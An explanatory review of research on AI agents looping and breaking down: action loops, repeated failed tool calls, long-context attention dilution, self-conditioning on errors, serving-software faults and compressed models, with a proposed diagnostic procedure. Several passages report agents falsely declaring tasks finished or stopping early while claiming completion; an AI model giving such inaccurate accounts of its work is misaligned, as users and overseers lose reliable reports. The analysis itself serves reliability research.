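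Other loops are cycles of several actions. *CURA* (2026) describes three runs in which an agent reopened the same pivot-table wizard about every 15 steps while switching between the mouse, macros and scripts. A rule that looks for repeated sequences of three actions finds some cycles but misses an agent that rotates through different wrong approaches, much as counting words misses a semantic loop.

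Coding agents can get stuck before they change any code. *SWE-smith* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent often got stuck while looking for the source of a bug, displaying one part of a file after another instead of using a search command.

### How often agents loop

Published rates of looping vary widely, partly because researchers use different rules for counting loops. Lee and Choi tested three small open models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Chen and colleagues used CodeGym, where agents solve problems through long sequences of tool calls. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested phone agents, *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a 4-billion-parameter web agent, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers models it identifies only by letter.

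Two other studies looked only at failed runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review 102 failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and assign each a main cause. *PrefixGuard* (2026) labelled 500 failures from four benchmarks and allowed more than one label per run.

| Study | Agent | What counted as a loop | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Choi | Qwen3-VL 8B, Qwen3-VL 30B, OpenCUA 7B | Same action as in the previous step | 32%, 30% and 7% of steps |
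| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Same call and same result as at any earlier step | 29% of runs |
| *Improving Methodologies* | "Model F" | Same tool and arguments at least three turns in a row | 12% of runs |
| *iOSWorld* | Qwen3.5 | At least three nearly identical actions in a row | 50% of failed runs |
| *BrowserForge* | BrowserForge 4B | Same point clicked at least four times with no change | 29% of runs |
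| *BrowserForge* | BrowserForge 4B | Back button used at least three times | 22% of runs |
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Scrolling up and down without new evidence or a new strategy | 31% of failed runs |
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Same action in the same state | 7% of failed runs |
| *PrefixGuard* | Several | At least two attempted repairs, after which the same problem remained | 24% of failed runs |

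Some of these rules also count harmless behaviour, such as a person pressing the back button three times while browsing a website. *iOSWorld* reports that its rule is unreliable for the strongest models, because a few similar swipes can be ordinary scrolling. It still relies on the rule for Qwen3.5 because that model's loops were extreme, with 38 identical swipes in a row in one case. The 37 repeats after the first swipe would have an even chance of occurring only if each had a probability of about 98 percent.

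The GPT-5.5 results show that action loops aren't confined to small models. Gan and colleagues also found repeated searches in 3 percent of failures and back-and-forth navigation between pages in 2 percent. Together with the two categories in the table, these loops account for 44 failures, or 27 percent of all 165 tasks.

But many agents fail in other ways. *CURA* examined 71 failures of a computer-use agent and found that only six had reached the step limit, four of them action loops. In *SWE-Next* (2026), 76 percent of a coding agent's failures came from patches that ran but didn't pass all the required tests. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found more repetition in failed runs than in successful ones, but many of the failures ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task done.

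An agent can get stuck in a loop and still complete its task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. This happened in 44 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, and the agent still completed 14 of those. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of the runs that contained a loop and 12 percent of those that didn't. Loops waste steps, which could explain the higher failure rate, but hard tasks could also cause both the looping and the failure.

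Sampling settings alone don't explain which agents loop. Lee and Choi ran OpenCUA with greedy decoding and the two Qwen models at a temperature of 0.7, yet OpenCUA repeated itself least. It more often stopped too early and claimed to have finished. *TIDE* (2026) points to inaccurate clicking as another cause, since loops of mostly clicks usually indicate repeated failed attempts to operate something on the screen.

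### Why a failed call comes back

Most harnesses leave a failed call and its error message in the context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid repeating the call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages.

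Each test item contained a request, any earlier steps that had worked, and a wrong call. Gumaan made the wrong calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out a required argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The measure was the difference between the log-probability of the wrong call before the attempt and after the harness had recorded its failure:

G = ln P(call | context before) − ln P(call | context after)

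G is positive when the failure made the call less likely. It was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, so the record of the failure multiplied the probability of each token in the call by about 2.8.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of which was correct. After the failure, the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 6 to 54 percent. With greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call again, token for token, on an average of 19 percent of the items, compared with none before the failure. The three models from the SmolLM2 family would have repeated the call on 27 to 43 percent of items, Qwen2.5 0.5B on 3 percent, and the other two models on none.

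The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have copied the call because it was already in their context. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had recorded the call. This version produced 83 percent of the increase in repetition. Adding that the call had failed made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because the error message mentioned the tool and its argument again.

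A second set of tests used short Python programs and the interpreter's real error messages. Here the messages did make the three models tested less likely to repeat the faulty program, but having the program in the context made repetition more likely, and this effect was typically about 61 times as large. Copying by induction heads would produce this pattern, although Gumaan did not look inside the models.

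Further tests on two of the models changed how the harness recorded a failed call. In the table, a positive number means the model was more likely to repeat the call than with the standard record. An increase of 0.7 doubles the call's probability, and 3.3 makes it about 28 times as likely.

| Change to the record | Change in the failed call's log-probability |
|---|---|
| More detailed error message with a hint | −0.20 (no clear effect) |
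| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Failure placed earlier in the context | −0.88 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −13.71 |
| A short description replaces the failed call | −16.37 |

The rows for two and three failures show self-reinforcement in an agent, even though every copy of the call comes with an error message. Most of the effect disappeared when the context contained a different failed call, so it depended largely on the particular text of the call, rather than on any failure making every plausible call more likely.

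### When the agent chooses its own calls

Gumaan then ran Qwen2.5 0.5B on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The first column below shows what the model saw after a failure. A repeat is a failed call identical to an earlier failed call in the same run. A run ended in a loop if it used up its steps and contained a repeated action.

| After a failure | Repeats among failed calls | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
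|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error message (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard, plus an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| No trace of the failure | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Description without the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Standard, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description, with exact repeats blocked | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it restored the context that had led to the call, and greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same context. Random sampling would sometimes have produced a different call. The 80 percent rate is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat.

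The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, but there were too few tasks to show a clear effect on repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. Blocking repeats reduced loops but did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one blocked run, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. Gumaan writes at one point that replacing failed calls with descriptions improved task success, but in the paper's results, success fell from 42 to 33 percent, which may be due to chance.

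Chen and colleagues ran a similar deletion test on a larger model, Qwen3 8B. They took 300 histories from CodeGym and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was present and in 48.8 percent when it was missing.

This seems to contradict Gumaan's first experiment, where the record made repetition more likely. But Gumaan had supplied wrong calls that the models were unlikely to write, so a record of those calls could easily make them more likely. In the deletion tests, the model had generated the call itself and was likely to generate it again without a record of having done so. A record can therefore both provide text to copy and indicate that the model needs to move on, and neither effect involves emotion.

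The copying effect may be weaker in a model like Gemini. In Gumaan's tests, the effect shrank as models got larger within each family, though no model had more than 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan fitted a line to the results that reached zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model could move that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The paper therefore treats the line as an indication of the trend's direction, not as a prediction.

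### New text in every round

The survival product that Chen and Wang used for verbatim loops requires a single possible context at each step. In an action loop, the environment adds text or a new screenshot after every call. A different error message, page or even timestamp can change the model's next action.

If a call fails in exactly the same way each time, the environment adds nothing new, and the context alternates between the same call and the same error. The chance that the loop lasts a given number of calls can then again be calculated by multiplying the agent's chances of repeating the call after each failure. When the results vary, those chances also depend on what the environment returned, so the calculation has to average over the possible results.

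*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a case close to exact repetition. A model had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. A failed move left the puzzle unchanged, so the model saw the same state again. According to Gumaan, making the observations less accurate raised the success rate by as much as 2.85 times. The study linked the improvement to fewer action loops, so even inaccurate new text may help an agent get unstuck.

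In an action loop, the model also finishes a message each round, so it can write new comments while repeating the same action. A detector that checks only the comments could miss this loop, and one that checks only the actions could miss a model that keeps restating the same plan while trying different tools.

Gemini's July session contained more than one kind of repetition. During the long series of failed repairs, its code, test results and comments changed, so the context was far from repeating exactly. These attempts resemble the failed repairs that *PrefixGuard* counted. Gemini wrote the 86 identical sentences later, in a single report, with no new input from the environment between them. The repeated chat message in the AI Village episode, by contrast, was an action loop.

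### The same impasse with and without self-reproach

Gumaan's agents are the clearest case of getting stuck without emotional language. Their instructions allowed them to reply only with a tool call, and the software cut each reply off after 32 tokens, which left almost no room for self-reproach. The other studies defined loops by the agents' actions and didn't report whether the agents' comments were emotional.

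Not every agent in these studies wrote neutrally. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a model that tried to quit but kept restating its intention, writing "I am giving up" as late as turn 71. The words sound defeated, but they could be a plan that the model failed to carry out.

Agents can therefore get stuck without using emotional language, which supports the repetition explanation. These studies don't rule out a distress-like internal state, because none of them looked for one and it might not show in an agent's words. Self-reproach could also still affect an agent's actions when it does appear.

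The most useful comparison would put the same model in the same impasse with and without self-reproach. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a suitable method for a different purpose. They save an agent's context just before a decision that is likely to go wrong, then have a model generate the next action. Researchers studying meltdowns could save a coding session after several failed repairs and make two versions, one with the original self-reproachful comments and one with neutral comments such as "The test failed again." Both versions would have the same code, failed edits and error messages.

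The neutral comments would also have to be as long and repetitive as the originals, because otherwise a difference between the versions might come from copying rather than emotion. Researchers would then generate many continuations of each version and count how often the agent repeats a failed edit, tries a new one, stops or deletes files. Similar counts would suggest that self-reproach does little to keep the agent stuck, while more repeated edits or deletions after self-reproach would show that the wording matters. Comparing ordinary sessions would be less informative, because self-reproach may appear mostly in sessions where the bug is hardest to fix.

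## Do long contexts cause the breakdowns?

Gemini's July session combined failed repairs, repeated comments and a long transcript, so the length of the context might have caused the breakdown. As a session grows, each attention head spreads its attention over more tokens, which can leave less for the user's instructions. The history also fills with the agent's own actions and comments, which gives the copying heads more to copy. On this hypothesis, the old text gradually influences the next token more and the instructions less, until the agent repeats itself.

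### How attention gets diluted

An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores for the tokens in the context into weights that add up to one. Suppose one relevant token, part of the user's instructions, has a score *g* points higher than each of *N* irrelevant tokens. Its weight is

w = e^g / (e^g + N)

Attention dilution is the drop in a relevant token's share of attention as the number of other tokens grows. If the relevant token's score exceeds every other token's by g = 7, its weight is e^g, or about 1,097 times theirs. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 1,097 / 2,097, or 52 percent of the attention. Among 100,000, it gets 1,097 / 101,097, or about 1 percent.

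A larger lead offsets it. To keep the weight at 52 percent, e^g has to grow a hundredfold along with *N*, so the lead must rise by ln(100) ≈ 4.6, to 11.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both conclude that the lead needed grows with the logarithm of the context length. A trained model may or may not produce such a lead. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed building the adjustment into the network, and models with this change were better at finding key information in long contexts.

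Dilution affects repeated text much less. Suppose an agent writes the same comment once every 1,000 tokens, and an attention head scores each copy 7 higher than other tokens. After 100,000 tokens there are 100 copies, which together get 52 percent of that head's attention. A single instruction with the same lead would get about 1 percent. Real scores are far less uniform, but the example shows how a longer context could shift attention from the agent's instructions to its history.

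*FocuSFT* (2026) reports that tokens at the beginning and end of a context get more attention regardless of their content. This may protect instructions at the start, but the first few tokens also act as "attention sinks", which absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. In a sample of only 4,096 tokens from an agent's session, a model with standard fine-tuning gave 13.5 percent of its attention to the content of the context. A different training method raised that to 41.4 percent, so a low share isn't simply a result of length.

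### A Pokémon agent beyond 100,000 tokens

The evidence closest to the Gemini meltdowns comes from Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It describes an agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. Once the context had grown "significantly beyond 100k tokens", the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal and doesn't report how often the agent repeated itself at shorter and longer contexts.

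The contents of the context also mattered. The harness summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and kept the summaries in the context. A false belief could spread through the summaries and the list of goals. Google calls this "context poisoning" and describes it as highly related to the looping. For example, the agent spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in a later remake of the game.

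Gemini also had periods of simulated "panic", in which it kept repeating that it had to heal its team or escape, and stopped using its navigation tool. Google links these episodes to situations such as low health in the game, not to a long context.

Other models also copy more when the prompt is longer. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in a model's reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. As the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 41.5 to 70.8 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0 to 29.7 percent for Claude, the least affected of seven models. A longer prompt contains more short sequences to match by chance, but chance can't explain why more than half of the ten-token sequences written by Qwen3.5 9B matched the prompt at 64,000 tokens. The models were copying from the problem, though, not from their own earlier failures,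 and some of the copying may have been useful quotation.

### Length without dilution

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of length from that of dilution. They put the information needed for a task at the beginning of the context, the question at the end, and filler in between. In the strictest test they masked the filler, so the model couldn't attend to it or copy from it. The filler's only effect was to move the question further from the information.

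Accuracy still fell with 30,000 masked tokens, by 50 points on simple sums and 20 on school maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 34 and 15 for Mistral 7B. Dilution can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues connect them to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards certain positions in the context.

Masking requires access to the model, so the tests on closed models used blank space instead. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on any of the four tasks and gained 6 on one.

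These tests measured wrong answers, not loops. A long context could still contribute to looping by making a problem harder. Most of the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on hard problems.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A long session also contains more of the model's own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of those mistakes by having a model keep a running total. At each turn the model received a word, looked up the word's number in a list and added it to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the latest addition was correct, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically count against the model.

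Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further when a history with the same number of turns contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided the length effect and were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

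By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned in a private draft before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. Their drafts did not refer back to those answers, and the harness removed old drafts from the context. A draft may not protect a model from its own self-reproach, however, since one Gemini user found the self-loathing in the draft itself.

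Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 percent of them resembled self-conditioning. This is a loose estimate. One of their examples is an agent that kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results, which could equally be an ordinary action loop.

### Do agents fail when their memory fills up?

The main evidence against the length hypothesis comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email, sets prices, and tells a sub-agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, but the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

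Each task is easy, but every model had runs that broke down, some with dramatic transcripts. These breakdowns usually started when the agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning it was due, although the goods came later that day. For each model, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
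|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

If a growing context caused the failures, sales should stop while the context is still growing. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the context had reached its full length. The longest delay was 51 days, for Sonnet. The correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the context filled is only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the sole explanation.

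The timing is better evidence than the correlation, which depends heavily on one row and rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that long contexts cause the breakdowns, because a model that sends many messages a day fills its window and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

The timing argument also has a gap, because the contents of a full window keep changing even though its length stays the same. Failed restocking attempts can replace the record of earlier sales, so self-conditioning could produce a late breakdown. And a window of 30,000 tokens can't show what happens beyond 100,000, where Google noticed the Pokémon agent repeating itself.

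In another test in the same study, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. This seems to favour the length hypothesis, but a larger window also keeps more old mistakes and repeated text, and performance declined over time even with the smallest one. A loop didn't require a long context, either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell anything.

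Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since released a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. The headline score averages five runs, so it can't show whether a run failed because of its context.

### Length, repeated text and recorded failure

In an ordinary session, a failed attempt makes the context longer, adds text that resembles earlier text, and leaves another failure in the context. Some experiments have changed one of these three factors while keeping the others roughly constant.

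| Experiment | What changed | What stayed much the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Length | The text the model could attend to | Accuracy fell |
| Sinha and colleagues | Share of earlier answers that were wrong | Number of turns | Accuracy fell, except in reasoning models |
| *Feedback That Backfires* | Whether the context reported a failure | The wrong call in the context | Most of the rise in repetition remained without the report |
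| *Feedback That Backfires* | Which wrong call had failed | Number of failures | Most of the rise disappeared when a different call had failed |

In the running-total task, errors already in the context made new errors more likely. In the tool-call tests, the repeated text contributed most to the model repeating a call. These outcomes differ because a model can get a sum wrong in a new way each time without looping, and it can repeat a call exactly without treating it as a failure.

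Longer sessions can also go wrong more often simply because they have more turns in which a meltdown can start. If the chance of one starting were 1 percent at every turn, whatever the context contained, half of all sessions would have had one by turn 69. To show that length itself matters, researchers have to measure the chance of a first meltdown at each turn among the sessions that haven't had one yet.

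*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B, without a reasoning draft, on a task with 400 short records. The model had to number its answers and flag any record it had seen before. Over 20 runs, the chance of a first flagging error rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second, but the numbering stayed correct in all 8,000 steps as the context grew.

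Other changes to the context broke the numbering easily. When Serval added irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although the prompt was only about 14 percent longer at step 100. A shorter block listing codes the model had already seen disrupted the count more. Serval also changed one of the small model's past numbers to a value 10 too high, at a context length the model could otherwise handle. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. In another 20 runs, with the correct number repeated before every message, it recovered within two steps.

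Shortening the history helps only if the model doesn't need the text that is removed. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on a running-total task by showing the model only its most recent turns, which worked because each new total depended only on the previous one. A coding agent with the same restriction could lose the record of which repairs it had already tried. Summaries don't reliably solve this problem. Chen and colleagues found that agents kept looping even when the summaries were designed to preserve their past actions.

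The number of tokens in Gemini's July session is unknown, so the session may never have come near the length at which the Pokémon agent began to repeat itself. Distressed language doesn't require a long context, since Gemma models can produce it within eight turns. If length contributed in July, it probably did so by making the bug harder to fix and by leaving more than 20 rounds of failure and self-reproach in the context.

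## Can a fault in the serving software look like a breakdown?

The explanations so far assume that Gemini's users saw what the model would normally have written. A fault in the software that runs a model can also cause repetition, and Google's phrase "infinite looping bug" sounds more like such a fault than like something the model learned in training.

The serving software is all the software between a model's weights and the text on the user's screen. Much of it is an inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, which loads the weights and generates tokens for many users at once.

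### From a request to a reply

A large provider runs copies of a model on many servers, and a router sends each request to one of them. If one group of servers has the wrong settings, only users whose requests go there get bad replies.

The chat template then turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. Models learn to rely on these markers in training. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ekka* that vLLM omitted the start-of-text marker when running Gemma 3, which lowered the model's scores on school maths problems. A template that mishandled the end-of-message marker could cause repetition, because the model might treat a finished answer as unfinished and write it again.

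The engine then calculates scores for the next token, usually with 16-bit numbers. These are precise to only two or three digits, so rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. A mismatch in precision can do more damage. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where combining 8-bit settings during model conversion with a 16-bit engine produced wrong tokens.

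The engine stores what the attention heads need from earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every token. If new tokens never reached the cache, the model could not attend to what it had just written and might write it again. Cho (2025), a developer, describes a bug in a vLLM feature that processes the shared beginning of several requests separately from the rest. Replies became repetitive when the engine processed 50 requests at once, but not when it processed 100. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* describes an SGLang setup in which the cache pointers led to the wrong places in memory.

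The sampling code picks each token using the model's scores. If a bug made it ignore the temperature and always take the most likely token, the model would loop as often as it does under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues also found a llama.cpp bug in which simultaneous requests shared a variable in the sampler, so one user's text could affect the words chosen for another.

Finally, the engine checks whether the new token is an end token. If the engine checks for the wrong token, the model has to keep writing after it has finished its answer. A model with no other fault would then probably loop, as most models did when Roush and colleagues disabled the end token.

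Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs reported in five engines up to December 2024. In 102 of them, the engine produced the wrong text:

| Main symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different output from another engine or setting | 17 |
| Wrong length, including replies that never stopped | 15 |
| Repeated strings | 13 |

One of the 13 bugs made the engine repeat the letter "e", so repetition is a known symptom of serving faults but not the usual one. These are counts of bug reports, so they don't show how many replies each bug affected.

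### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of serving faults. It traces the poor replies that Claude models gave some users in August and early September 2025 to three separate faults that overlapped in time.

The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, the router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context of one million tokens. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to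 go to the same server as the earlier ones, so one user could have a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

On August 25, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models. The servers occasionally assigned high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2.

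The last fault was in the sampling code. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which have to agree on the most likely tokens. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so their results could differ, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate error in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It gives no traffic figures for this fault or for the corrupted output.

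Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The sampling fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The postmortem does not mention loops or self-reproach. The sampling fault would tend to break a verbatim loop, because it removed the most likely token, which late in a loop is the token that continues it. But the fault could prolong a reply if it removed the end token.

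### Repetition from later faults

A fault in Claude Code caused repetition in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on March 26 was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

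The fault was in the harness, and the inference engine worked normally throughout. The result resembles what happened when Chen and colleagues deleted the record of an agent's latest call.

Heavy load may have caused similar problems for Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's blog post, reports that users of its GLM-5 models saw garbled output, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks.

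### Compressed models

Providers can also make a model more prone to loops by compressing it, even if all the software works as intended. One form of compression, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number can take 16, and a 2-bit number can take four.

Small models often loop at very low precision. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a version compressed to about 2.8 bits per weight and given extra training to make up for the lost precision. On competition maths problems, 70 percent of the compressed model's answers ended in repeated text, compared with 12 percent for the original. On easier school problems, the figures were 30 and 2 percent. Both models finished their answers at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens, and the difference appeared later. This fits the idea that small errors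 build up as a model continues from its own text.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) found loops in 90 percent of answers from a 2-bit Qwen3 8B and 18 percent from a 2-bit Qwen3 32B at temperature 0.6. Some loops began before the model had an answer, and others began after it had found one and failed to stop. The same two models finished their reasoning in at least 99.9 percent of cases at 4 bits. *Right On Q* (2026) found almost no repetitive errors in two smaller Qwen3 models at full precision and many more at 2 or 3 bits.

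In an agent, quantisation may affect only what the model writes. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 3-bit Qwen3 30B wrote 23.5 percent more reasoning tokens than the original, while its average number of tool calls rose only from 7.44 to 7.46. The study also found that quantised models repeated more of their reasoning steps.

Pruning removes parts of a model instead of storing them less precisely. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) separated the two effects in Ornith-1.5-122B, a model that sends each token through a few of the 256 experts in each layer. Jha removed 192 experts from every layer, left the rest unchanged, and tested three versions on 120 programming problems.

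| Version | Problems solved | Verbatim loops that ran to the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| All experts, 4-bit | 110 | 0 |
| All experts, 2-bit | 107 | 0 |
| A quarter of the experts, 2-bit | 71 | 44 |

The two 2-bit versions differed only in whether experts had been pruned, so pruning caused the loops. Quantisation to 2 bits had caused many loops in the smaller Qwen3 models but caused none here. Model size may explain the difference, but the studies also used different quantisation methods and problems.

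Google has not published what precision it used to serve Gemini in July 2025. In these studies, compression severe enough to cause frequent loops usually also made the model much worse at its tasks. If Google had compressed Gemini that heavily, users would probably have noticed errors and loops in all kinds of requests, not mainly self-reproach during failed coding.

### What "infinite looping bug" could mean

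Kilpatrick's phrase could refer to a serving fault, a missing stop condition or a behaviour the model learned in training, since developers use "bug" for all three. Google's later statement doesn't identify the cause, because the updates Google shipped could have been software patches or a retrained model. Its figure of less than 1 percent of traffic is also inconclusive. Anthropic's routing error began at a similar level, but a learned behaviour that appears only in rare situations could be just as uncommon.

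The July transcript is fluent and stays on the subject, unlike most of the faulty output that Liu and colleagues catalogued, but this doesn't rule out a serving fault. In another case Gu and colleagues describe, vLLM limited how far back Gemma 3 could look in every layer, instead of in five out of every six. The model still wrote tidy arithmetic, but it priced a $29 sandwich order at $100. Developers took three months to find the cause.

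A missing stop condition could explain why the 86 sentences went on for so long, but not the despondent comments before them. Gemini had to end its output normally each time it called a tool to run another test, so its end tokens were evidently working for most of the session. The fault would have to be limited to the final report. A stop fault seems more likely in the Gemini 3.1 Pro session that filled hundreds of lines with "Done" and "End thought". The model may have been writing its end marker as ordinary words, which the software would not recognise as a stop signal.

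Looping also continued in later Gemini models, and Google's documentation links it to low temperature settings. This suggests that at least some of the looping comes from the models rather than from one faulty software release.

### How to tell a serving fault from learned behaviour

An investigator would start by saving the exact tokens the model received, along with the model version and sampling settings. The visible transcript isn't enough, because it omits the template's markers and any text the harness removed.

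The next step is to rerun the same context many times on the original system. Jha found that rerunning the same model changed the outcome on many problems, so one reply without a loop proves little. If a model loops in 10 percent of replies, there is a 12 percent chance of seeing no loops in 20 attempts, and it takes 44 attempts to bring that chance below 1 percent. The investigator should also clear the cache between runs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a vLLM bug report in which the first request produced different output from later ones that reused its cached states.

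The investigator would then run the same context on a different engine, and separately at full precision, without changing anything else. If the loop disappears, that doesn't prove there was a fault, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and therefore all the text after it. Lazaridis and colleagues saw two of the Gemma 4 loops they studied disappear when they changed software.

Comparing token probabilities on a fixed text avoids this problem. Both engines read the saved transcript, and the investigator compares the probabilities they assign at each position, especially to the first repeated sentence and to the end token. Rounding always causes small differences, so Gu and colleagues measure them against the rounding error of a trusted engine:

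R = (distance between the suspect engine's output and the exact output) / (distance between the trusted engine's output and the exact output)

Both engines run at low precision, and the "exact" output comes from the trusted engine at full precision. A ratio near 1 means the suspect engine's error is no larger than ordinary rounding would produce. When Gu and colleagues measured this ratio for individual components of real engines, it was mostly well below 1.5 for sound components and ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for faulty ones.

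Last, the investigator would send unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes or translations, to the same servers. A serving fault does not depend directly on a conversation's subject, so it should also damage some of these replies. The prompts need to be as long as the original and the servers as busy, because some faults appear only at certain prompt lengths or loads.

| Result | Likely explanation |
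|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts also produce loops or garbled text | Serving fault or severe compression |
| Probabilities differ between engines by much more than rounding | Fault in one of the engines |
| Loops become rare at full precision on the same engine | Compression or a precision error |
| The model produces its end token but the reply continues | Missing stop condition |
| Loops and probabilities are much the same on every system | Learned behaviour |

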